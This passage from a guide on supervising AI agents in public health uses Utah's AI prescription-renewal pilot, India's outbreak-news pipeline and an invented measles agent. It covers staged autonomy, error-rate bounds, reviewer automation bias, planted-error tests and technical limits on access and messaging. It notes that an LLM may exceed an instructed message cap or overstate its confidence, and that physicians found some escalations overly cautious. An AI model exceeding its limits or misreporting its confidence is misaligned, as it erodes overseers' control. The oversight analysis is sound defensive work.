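2. **Full later review.** For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. **Sampled review.** Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

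Press accounts differ from the signed agreement, which covers 250 patients in total in the first phase and requires review of every decision for the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post, describes a first phase of 250 requests in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase. The Office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the state may have changed these terms later. A count for each group would be much stricter, because the drug list has nine classes and physicians would review up to 2,250 requests before release. Under the agreement's total of 250 patients, many of the 192 medicines would have one or two patients, or none.

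The third phase would catch common errors but could miss rare ones for a long time. If the system handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets ten seriously wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about 65%. If there is only one serious error, the 10% sample will miss it nine times out of ten.

The agreement also sets no performance threshold for starting the next phase. Doctronic must report how often its system approves renewals, how often physicians agree and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but no error rate automatically returns the system to an earlier phase. Utah's newer pilots are stricter in some ways. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. August AI will also refill prescriptions, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox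 Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's service as limited to stable adults. A third company, Nolla Health, prescribes only eight topical acne treatments. Physicians review prescriptions for its first 100 patients before release, those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

### What the first five months showed

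In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare describe the state's data sheet, but neither gives the number of requests behind these percentages. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

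The two agreement rates cited, 91% and 97%, come from the same cases. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 for renewal, the first physician agreed with about 66 of these, and the second accepted about four more.

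The 91% is the fairer measure of agreement, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the figure but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the cases the first ones approved, they might have questioned some. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it also means that agreement with one physician is only a rough guide to whether a renewal is safe.

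Both percentages have a larger weakness, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the system had gathered. A dispensing record lists the medicines a patient collected but does not reliably include a recent blood test or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. If the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, the system and the physician will probably both approve the renewal. The Office acknowledged in its May memo that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to link their full health records or have a free telehealth appointment, because requiring either would shut out people who have no regular doctor. A measles agent's reviewers would have the same problem if they saw only its draft list and not the interview notes.

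According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September, based on later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER, a public radio station, published in October. That is about a quarter, far below 72%. The two figures may count different things, because a request can end before the system makes any recommendation, for instance if the patient cannot prove their identity. A report on an agent should therefore account for every case from first contact to final outcome.

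### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately and objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members also worried about particular drugs on the list, refills for patients no doctor had seen, and liability. "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said in March.

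The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision in the first phase. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported monthly and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot. The state also invited the board to examine the data.

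The reply is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't settle whether the second should begin. The officials' only stated condition for starting the second phase was that Doctronic first demonstrate "consistent safety", which they did not define. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction in a letter to the board's chair, acknowledging the physician review in the current phase but objecting to any plan that would let an AI system approve renewals without it.

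Independent review came late. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique from JAMA Health Forum, found no plans for an independent evaluation after launch. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, so the company was producing the evidence used to decide how much autonomy its product received. In June the Office told Reason that it was exploring the use of outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). By about August it had started an independent review and formed a working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state has since added outside evaluators to its wider programme, as KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews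 in the acne pilot.

Around August, seven months after launch, the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients on 19 November, nearly four weeks after the original 12-month agreement was due to end, which suggests that the state extended it. A health department could avoid much of this dispute by showing its planned stages to nurses, the medical officer and an outside reviewer before launch, and by agreeing with them on what would stop the agent from advancing to the next stage.

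### How much a clean run proves

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so this record reflects both the system's work and theirs. To judge the system alone, reviewers have to count the serious errors in its recommendations, including those that a physician stopped. The Office received risk ratings for the disagreements between the system and physicians, and none was above "minor-to-moderate risk".

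An agent that has made no serious errors in *n* cases may still make them later, and the 3/*n* rule from the silent trial gives a 95% upper limit on their rate. If each case goes seriously wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

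After 250 clean cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, a department needs about 3,000 clean cases. One serious error raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.5% after 1,000 cases. Whether such a limit is acceptable depends on how many actions the agent takes and how much harm each could do. For an agent that sends 5,000 messages a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 15 serious errors a year.

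The rule assumes that cases are independent, but public health cases rarely are. Twenty measles reports from one outbreak may come from the same laboratory and school, so an agent that reads one correctly will probably read the rest correctly too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 reports per outbreak and *ρ* at 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 200 reports count as about 69 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to about 4.3%. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that Utah's patients often return for a second or third prescription. Those requests form clusters too.

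Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only a share *s* of the serious ones, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). If they notice half, a department needs 6,000 cases in which they found no serious errors to rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000.

| Cases with no serious error found | Independent cases, perfect reviewers | Reviewers notice half of errors | Clusters of 20, *ρ* = 0.1 | Both problems |
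|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

A department can estimate *s* by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find, as long as someone removes the ones they miss before they do harm. It can estimate *ρ* only roughly, so it should try several values. None of these limits applies to kinds of case that were missing from the run. For example, if all of a department's clean cases had English interview notes, the limits don't apply to cases with Somali notes.

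### Duplicates, messages and exclusion from school

The invented measles agent takes several actions, and each one has its own highest rung.

The agent can gain the most independence in **duplicate removal**. It should start by collecting evidence on doubtful pairs, which a nurse then merges or keeps apart. Later, it can merge pairs itself after she approves. Whether it may ever merge before review depends on who uses the record in the meantime. In the twins' case, the wrong merge in the fourth step had corrupted the contact list by the twelfth, and a message went out at noon, so a review that evening would have been too late. Merges in an active investigation should therefore stay on the second rung. In closed cases, a nurse can review the week's merges on Friday and undo mistakes from the original entries. If the register produces 60 doubtful pairs a week across all diseases, the department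 will have about 3,000 results within a year. The fourth rung would then be realistic for closed cases, but a single merge of two different people that affects anyone's care should send the agent back to the second.

**Messages to families** should stop at the second rung, where the agent prepares the text and the list but sends the messages only after the nurse has approved both. With 200 measles reports in a season, the county would need 15 seasons to collect 3,000 cases, even if they were independent. It could pool results with other counties, but their registers and schools differ. Even after a longer run without errors, a sent message could not be recalled. Some messages carry much less risk, such as asking the school office for a class attendance list without naming the sick child. These could move to the third rung if staff check every request the same day.

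**Exclusion from school** should always stay at the first stage. During a measles outbreak, health officers may order exposed children who have no proof of immunity to stay at home, commonly for 21 days. The agent can assemble each child's vaccination record, class and date of exposure, but the officer should read the file and issue the order personally. An approval button would be risky because a busy officer could exclude 25 children with one click. This limit applies however well the agent has performed, since the law gives the decision to an accountable official.

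The department should also check how changing one of these limits affects the others. If duplicate removal moves up a rung, more of the nurse's contact lists will depend on merges that nobody has checked yet. She may need to see which names come from merged records before she approves the messages.

### When the supplier changes the model

A safety record applies only to the version of an agent that was tested. Suppliers replace models, rewrite instructions and adjust how readily a system escalates, and each change can alter its behaviour in unintended ways. Doctronic's protocol provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. One of its chief executives, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. That might help patients, but the physicians reviewed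 a version that escalated more often, and the agreement does not require a new test or a return to the first phase after such a change. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original product received.

A health department's contract should fix the model version and require notice of any change, with enough time to test before the old version disappears. When a new version arrives, staff should retest:

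- **Every sandbox case, several times.** The cases that call for stopping matter most, because a more capable model may finish tasks that the old one handed over.
- **The approval points.** A new model may use tools in ways that the old one never tried, so testers should confirm that the software still blocks every unapproved action.
- **Recent live cases.** Staff run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and judge only the cases where the results differ.
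- **Results for each language and group.** An improvement on average can hide a decline for some people.

Comparing the two versions on stored cases saves a great deal of work, because a nurse has to judge only the cases on which they disagree, which might be 15 out of 500. But the stored inputs will not contain results from a registry that only the new version searches. And even if 500 independent cases reveal no new serious error, the rate of such errors could still be 0.6%, six times the limit that 3,000 clean cases gave the old version.

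After a change of model, an agent on the third or fourth rung should therefore return to the second while staff collect new evidence. Minor changes, such as a corrected phone number in a template, don't require this step if ordinary software confirms that nothing else is different. The agent should also return to the second rung after changes within the department, such as a new laboratory format or a revised vaccination guideline, because these can break it even if its model has not changed.

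Some suppliers update a model without warning. Running the agent on a small set of fixed cases in the sandbox every morning can reveal this. An agent's answers vary between runs, so staff should react to a clear shift in the results instead of a single odd answer.

### Emergencies and skipped rungs

An outbreak creates strong pressure to move an agent to the next stage early. Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to approve each measles case. With 40 cases a day, this takes nearly seven hours, or one nurse's whole shift. With 200 cases it takes 33 hours, and the wait for approval may cause some families to miss the 72-hour window for vaccination.

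Utah makes a similar case for its pilot, although it is not responding to a sudden emergency. In its May memo, the Office cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and argues that any safety analysis must count the harm that easier renewals could prevent. The argument is sound in principle, but it needs evidence that the system delivers the benefit. When the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January, it promised to track refill timeliness, adherence and cost (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Three months in, the Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

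An emergency also weakens the evidence for widening the agent's powers. The agent's record comes from a quieter period, with complete notes and familiar laboratories. In a large outbreak it may have to deal with temporary clinics, rushed interviews and new guidance, while the staff who would review its actions have the least time. A plan to review every action afterwards can then result in no review at all, because the queue grows faster than staff can read it.

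The department can relieve much of the pressure without skipping a stage. Reviewers from neighbouring counties can approve cases remotely. The department can sort the queue by how much of the 72 hours remains, so that the nurse first sees the families whom a vaccine can still help. It can also prepare and approve a general message to the whole school in advance, because that message does not depend on a correct list of contacts for each case.

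If the department still wants an emergency promotion, it should write the terms before an emergency begins. The terms should list the actions that may move up, limit the move to one rung, and name the officer who can authorise it. The permission should expire after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the officer renews it after reading the latest errors. Exclusion orders and messages that reveal a diagnosis should stay on their current rung. Staff should review a random sample every day, even when they cannot review everything, and the agent should return to its old rung if they miss a day.

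## Keeping people able to judge and intervene

Every level of the autonomy ladder relies on people to catch the agent's errors, before or after it acts. A nurse with an approval button may not catch them. Besides being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to judge the output, room to think, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene, according to work cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of healthcare AI.

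For the measles agent, this means the nurse sees the laboratory report and the interview notes as well as the draft contact list. She has traced enough contacts herself to find it odd that a boy who takes the school bus has no listed contacts outside his class, and she has time to look into it. She can reject the draft without having to justify the delay to a manager who counts completed cases. If any of these conditions is missing, she may approve a bad list in good faith.

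*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible standards for successful oversight. People and software together should do better than the software alone, or at least no worse than the people without it. A silent trial provides both baselines.

### Approving, watching and reviewing later

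Approval before an action is the only form of oversight that can prevent an irreversible error. It fails when the reviewer has nothing to compare the draft with, or when requests come so often that she approves them out of habit. Waiting for approval can also do harm, for example when a family is near the end of the 72-hour window for vaccination.

A person can instead watch the agent work and interrupt it, which suits slow actions. Even with a perfect stop control, nobody can interrupt 400 text messages that go out within a minute. Staff could have the agent send 20 messages, then wait half an hour for replies before it continues. Watching also fails when an error leaves no visible sign, like the missing classroom in the twins' case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks people have overlooked problems that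 an automated system failed to flag.

Reviewing an agent's work afterward avoids delays, but it stops working if reviews fall behind or the sample is too small to include rare errors. Reviewers should also work backward from some outcomes, such as a child who fell ill but was on no contact list. If they read only completed runs, they will probably miss people the agent left out.

### How India verifies outbreak news

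Since April 2022, staff at India's National Centre for Disease Control (NCDC) have been checking possible outbreaks that software finds in the news. Pant, Grandhe and colleagues (2025), in *Health Sentinel*, describe the software, which covers 13 languages and 122 human and animal diseases. It works in a fixed order:

1. It collects new articles and keeps only the headline and summary of each. It discards foreign websites, older articles and unsupported languages.
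2. A classifier removes articles that report no health event, which make up about 87% of those left.
3. Translation software puts the remaining articles into English.
4. A filter keeps articles that mention both a disease and a place in India.
5. An LLM extracts each event as five fields: the disease, the place, whether the report concerns cases or deaths, whether the count is new or cumulative, and the number.
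6. Further steps standardise the names and group reports of the same event from the same day.
7. NCDC's experts compare the events with epidemiological indicators from the area before anyone acts on them.

Health Sentinel is a fixed pipeline with human verification, not an agent. Its record is still useful to a department planning to supervise an agent, because few public health systems have published figures on how much output people had to check.

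By mid-2025, after roughly 1,170 days, the software had processed over 300 million articles and found over 95,000 events, of which staff had shortlisted over 3,500. That is about 81 events a day, of which staff shortlisted about three. The daily load has since grown to around 150 events from 375,000 articles. Assuming an expert needs five minutes per event, reviewing 81 events would take just under seven hours, and reviewing 150 would take twelve and a half.

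Not all the events that staff left off the shortlist were false alarms. According to Pant and colleagues, some were duplicates that the software had failed to group, and others were seasonal outbreaks at the expected time or diseases that are always present in the area. The shortlisted share is therefore not the same as the share of real alerts in the rare-event calculation, but staff reviewing the events may be similarly tempted to skim.

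In November 2025, a report by the news agency IANS, *India to leverage AI, real-time data analytics to boost disease surveillance*, credited the NCDC's system with a 150% increase in detection capacity and a 98% reduction in workload, but gave no method for either figure.

Pant and colleagues explain that the 150% increase means the surveillance system published two and a half times as many events as in earlier years, when people did all the scanning. The software also covers far more news sources than staff did, which is a benefit. But the increase comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the COVID-19 pandemic may have distorted the earlier years. Publishing more events also does not establish that India found more outbreaks or found them sooner.

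The 98% is harder to interpret. It cannot be the share of articles that staff no longer have to read, because 150 events from 375,000 articles would be a reduction of 99.96%. Reading every article would also be an unfair baseline, since Pant and colleagues consider it impractical to screen so many by hand. A useful figure would be the change in staff hours per published event after the software was introduced.

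Neither claim provides much information about missed outbreaks. In a test on 610 articles that reported events, the best model overall, GPT-4o-Mini, extracted at least one event from 92% and none from the other 49 or so. All the test articles came from an earlier system in which people scanned the news, so the test could not include events those people had overlooked. The software also sometimes mistranslates the names of diseases and places, which lowers its performance in languages other than English.

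In 2024, the software supplied 96% of the events that the surveillance system published, and manual scanning supplied the other 4%. The software may miss more than 4% of events, because staff will find fewer of its misses if they scan less by hand than they used to. A better check would be to have a few people scan a random sample of news sources without seeing the software's output. If they found 40 events and the software had found 36 of them, its sensitivity to events of that kind would be about 90%. Neither the software nor this check would detect outbreaks that never reach the news.

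### What happens when the advice is wrong

NCDC's experts can compare each event with evidence the software has not processed. Several experiments have tested how well health professionals do when an AI system's answer is wrong. These experiments concern individual diagnosis, but the reviewer's task is similar to that of a nurse checking a draft.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three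 of the cases.

The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of their cases contained errors, so if scores fell only on those cases, they fell by about 28 points on average. The trial had no group without an LLM, so it does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

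Schlicker and colleagues did measure unaided performance, using a diagnostic AI that was not an LLM. They asked 48 people, 30 of them physicians and 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy in stages from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Among those who also classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, unaided accuracy did not decline, so the fall came from the AI's advice. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 37.5% had noticed.

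An AI system's errors can be harder to catch after it has performed well. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with the help of suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. People reviewing a measles agent that has done well for months could miss its errors in the same way.

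*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, is more reassuring. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying. But the notes could be similar on average even if physicians followed wrong suggestions in a few cases.

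These experiments tested advice, and none measured how often people supervising an agent approve its actions without reading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the closest evidence, an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens have this problem, because a nurse can approve with one click but has to write an explanation to refuse. A department should record how often its reviewers approve a draft within a few seconds or without opening any of the sources.

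### Which remedies helped

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who each worked through six cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged across three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

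The result is encouraging, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either one could have produced it. The three LLMs may also make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could then make a reviewer less careful.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without an LLM, though part of the benefit may be that GPT-4 was right more often when it produced its reasoning. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much like those who saw an answer with little or no explanation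 (25–31%). Radiologists given a list of five possible diagnoses did worst, following a wrong first suggestion in 63–80% of cases.

Citations can both help and mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an LLM's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the LLM was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

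These numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomise whether a citation looked convincing, so the questions with convincing but wrong citations may have been harder. A department should still show sources, because a nurse cannot check a draft without them, but it should not assume that a linked source makes a draft safe.

Schlicker and colleagues tested another common proposal, having people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. This did not improve performance overall. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, people who decided first did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding first may still help people keep their skills, though it takes longer.

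### Responsibility without control

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Most expected agents to take over routine paperwork and coordination, but not the responsibility for that work. One physician said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it’s still me who is responsible."

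Interviewees also expected new work from checking entries, handling exceptions and correcting mistakes, which Mache and colleagues call second-order workload. One nurse worried about being unable to stop thinking about work after a shift while the system kept running. Others wanted clear rules about which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval.

The interviews mostly record expectations, since few health professionals have worked with agents. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers explained agentic AI to them beforehand, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the mismatch they describe is a practical problem for a health department. If a nurse is responsible for the measles agent's contact lists, she needs the power to reject or change a list or stop the run, and the department has to count checking the lists as part of her workload. When her shift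 ends, another named person should take over, or the agent should hold its requests until morning.

### Where the measles agent should stop

A twelve-step measles run needs only two or three approval points if the department chooses them well.

| Agent's action | Form of oversight | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Search a registry | Automatic identity check and later review of a sample | The trace, including each person whose record the agent opened |
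| Merge two entries in an active case | Approval before the agent uses the merged record | Both original entries side by side |
| Ask a school for an attendance list | Approval at first, later a same-day review | The request and the school's contact details |
| Message families | Approval just before sending | The text, every recipient and the reason each one is on the list |
| Exclude a child from school | The health officer decides and writes the order | The original laboratory report and vaccination records |

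A person approves messages just before they are sent, because sending can't be undone. They approve merges early, because a wrong merge, like that of the twins, is hard to spot in the finished contact list.

The approval screen should make it easy to check names carefully, and rejecting a name should take no more effort than approving it. Each name could link to the line it came from in the interview notes or attendance list. A colour could mark uncertain names, preferably based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the date of birth matches in two registries. An LLM's rating of its own confidence is less reliable, because it may be high even when the LLM is wrong. Every month, staff should check how many of the names not marked as uncertain were correct.

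A high agreement rate, like the 91% among Utah's physicians, could come from a good agent or from inattentive reviewers. A coordinator could find out which by planting an error in every tenth draft, for example by removing a classmate or adding a child from another school. The software would reverse the error as soon as the nurse had made her decision.

Of the 22 or so faulty drafts expected in a season of 200 measles reports, about four get through if nurses catch 80%, and about 14 if they catch only 35%. If nurses catch 16 of 20 planted errors in a season, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is too wide to judge individual nurses, so the department should use the test to improve the screen or reduce the workload. Staff should know about the test, but not which drafts contain planted errors.

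Somebody also has to look at the combined results from all reviewers, because one nurse sees too few drafts to notice a gradual decline. Suppose three nurses check a total of 160 drafts a week, and the share that needs correction rises from 5% to 15%. Each nurse would go from about three corrections a week to eight, which she could put down to a bad week. The total would rise from 8 to 24, which is much harder to overlook.

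Nurses should also continue to do some cases from start to finish without the agent. This preserves the skill they need to judge its drafts and lets the department carry on if the agent goes out of service. Choosing these cases at random lets the department compare current results with and without the agent.

### How many nurses the checking takes

Suppose that preparing a contact list by hand takes 90 minutes and checking the agent's draft takes 10. The agent hands over 15% of cases, and nurses do another 5% by hand for practice. For *N* reports a day, the work takes

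*N* × (0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 90) = 26*N* minutes.

Each nurse has six hours a day for this work after breaks, meetings and other calls, and the department allows her at most 12 approvals a day. These numbers are assumptions, and a department should replace them with times from its own trial.

| Reports a day | Checking drafts | Cases by hand | Nurses with the agent | Nurses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
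| 5 | 40 minutes | 1.5 hours | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 200 | 26.7 hours | 60 hours | 15 | 50 |

With 40 reports a day, the agent saves a lot of work, but the department still needs three nurses. A manager who budgeted only for ten-minute approvals would have hired one or two. Nurses spend most of their time on the cases they handle by hand. If the agent handed over 30% of cases instead of 15%, their work would rise from about 17 hours to 25, and the department would need five nurses.

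Reducing unnecessary handovers is a better way for managers to save time than shortening the checks, provided that the agent still stops when it should. Cutting each check from ten minutes to two would save about four of the 17 hours, but it would remove most of the protection that the checks provide.

The cap matters most in a surge. With 200 reports a day, the department could suspend the practice cases and save about 13 hours, but it would still need 15 nurses to stay within 12 approvals each. If it cannot find them, the less urgent drafts should wait. Without a cap, the nurses would have to check faster, which would lead to extra errors that nobody had decided to accept.

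The calculation leaves out sick leave, planted errors and the time IT staff spend on the system. It also covers only contact lists. Nurses still have to interview families and answer their questions.

### The case against constant approval

Critics of tight oversight reasonably argue that an agent is pointless if a person has to approve everything it does. If the measles agent stopped for approval at all twelve steps, 40 cases would produce 480 requests a day. The nurse would have to keep returning to each case, and she might do the work faster herself. She would also spend most of her attention on harmless database searches, and might get so used to approving them that she approved a message to parents without checking it.

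The usual advice is to match the amount of review to the risk. A rough calculation can help to decide where approval is worth the time. Suppose a share *e* of actions is wrong, the reviewer catches a share *s* of the errors, and each uncaught error takes *H* minutes to fix. Approval then saves an average of *e* × *s* × *H* minutes per action, and is worthwhile if the check takes less time than that.

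Suppose that 5% of attendance requests go to the wrong school office, that the nurse would catch 80% of these mistakes, and that each takes 15 minutes to fix. Approval then saves an average of 0.6 minutes per request, which doesn't justify a two-minute check. For messages to families, suppose that 2% of runs have the wrong recipient list and that calling everyone to correct the mistake takes 30 hours. If the nurse again catches 80% of mistakes, approval saves an average of about 29 minutes per run, and the check takes ten. These estimates count only staff time. Including the harm to a child who misses a vaccine dose would make the case for approval much stronger.

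A more serious objection is that human review can make a good system worse. In the first stage of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right only 81% of the time because they sometimes overrode correct answers. When the AI deteriorated, participants using it did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without it. Requiring approval therefore gives some protection if an agent deteriorates, but reviewers may also spoil good drafts, and departments should count those too. If nurses rarely improve the agent's attendance requests and sometimes delay or spoil them, it is better to review the requests after they are sent. If the same were true of messages to families, that would be a reason to improve the nurses' screen, training or workload, since nobody can correct those messages after they go out.

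## Limiting access, keeping records and stopping the agent

Technical limits still hold when a tired nurse approves a bad contact list or an agent attempts an action that nobody foresaw, provided that ordinary software enforces them outside the LLM. For example, a messaging service can refuse to send more than 30 messages. Instructing the LLM to message no more than 30 families does not enforce the limit, because the LLM may try to send a 31st message anyway.

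### What the measles agent can reach

The agent needs its own account in every system it uses, not a nurse's login. The case register then shows which changes came from the agent, and IT staff can cut off its access without locking out the nurse. Some older registers only allow accounts for named people, so the department may have to pay the supplier to add one for the agent.

Reading and writing should be separate permissions. One account could read the case register without being able to change it, and another could only add draft lists to the nurse's queue. If the agent tries to merge the twins' records, the register blocks the change. When a nurse approves a merge, a small program can carry out that merge and nothing else. Her approval should cover the exact change on her screen, so the program rejects the request if anything in it changes afterwards.

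The agent's access to read records should also be limited. A search could return only names, dates of birth and record numbers, and the software would open a full record only if it matched the laboratory report. This would have kept the agent from opening the record of the other boy with the same name. For classmates on the school's attendance list, the registry could return only measles vaccination dates. However, a record with a misspelled name or a wrong birth date would fail the match, and the nurse would have to find it herself.

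The agent should pass on only the ID of a contact's record, rather than supply phone numbers or write messages freely. Software then looks up the family's phone number and fills in an approved template with the date of exposure and the clinic's opening hours. This way, the agent has no means of sending the contact list to an outside address. A template doesn't help if the wrong child is on the list, and a nurse has to write to families whose situation the template doesn't fit.

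Capping the number of messages an agent can send limits how far a mistake can spread. If an agent can send *r* messages an hour and staff take *t* hours to notice a fault, at most *r* × *t* wrong messages go out. A cap of 30 per case would have protected most of the 400 families in the earlier example, and a nurse could raise it when a whole school really was exposed.

The department also needs an overall cap on messages per hour, because one fault can affect many cases. Suppose it has 40 cases a day with 25 families each, or 1,000 messages. Sending them at 30 an hour would take 33 hours, which is too slow for a vaccine that must be given within 72 hours of exposure. Sending them at 150 an hour would take under seven hours, but a fault that staff noticed after two hours could reach 300 families.

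Permissions should expire, for example when a case closes or after 24 hours, so that a stolen password or forgotten agent soon loses access. But with a 24-hour limit, if a school replies on the second day, the agent must wait for a nurse to renew its permission.

Finally, staff need a way to undo changes. The register should keep both original entries after a merge, and the old value of any field that changes. The system should also log which later steps used the merged record, because restoring the twins' entries does not correct a contact list made from that record. The software can hold approved messages for ten minutes so that the nurse can cancel them.

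### How a children's hospital restricted its agents

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a children's hospital's records for patients who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease and could benefit from genome sequencing. The system is designed for individual care, and the researchers tested it only on past records at one hospital, but its restrictions would also suit a health department.

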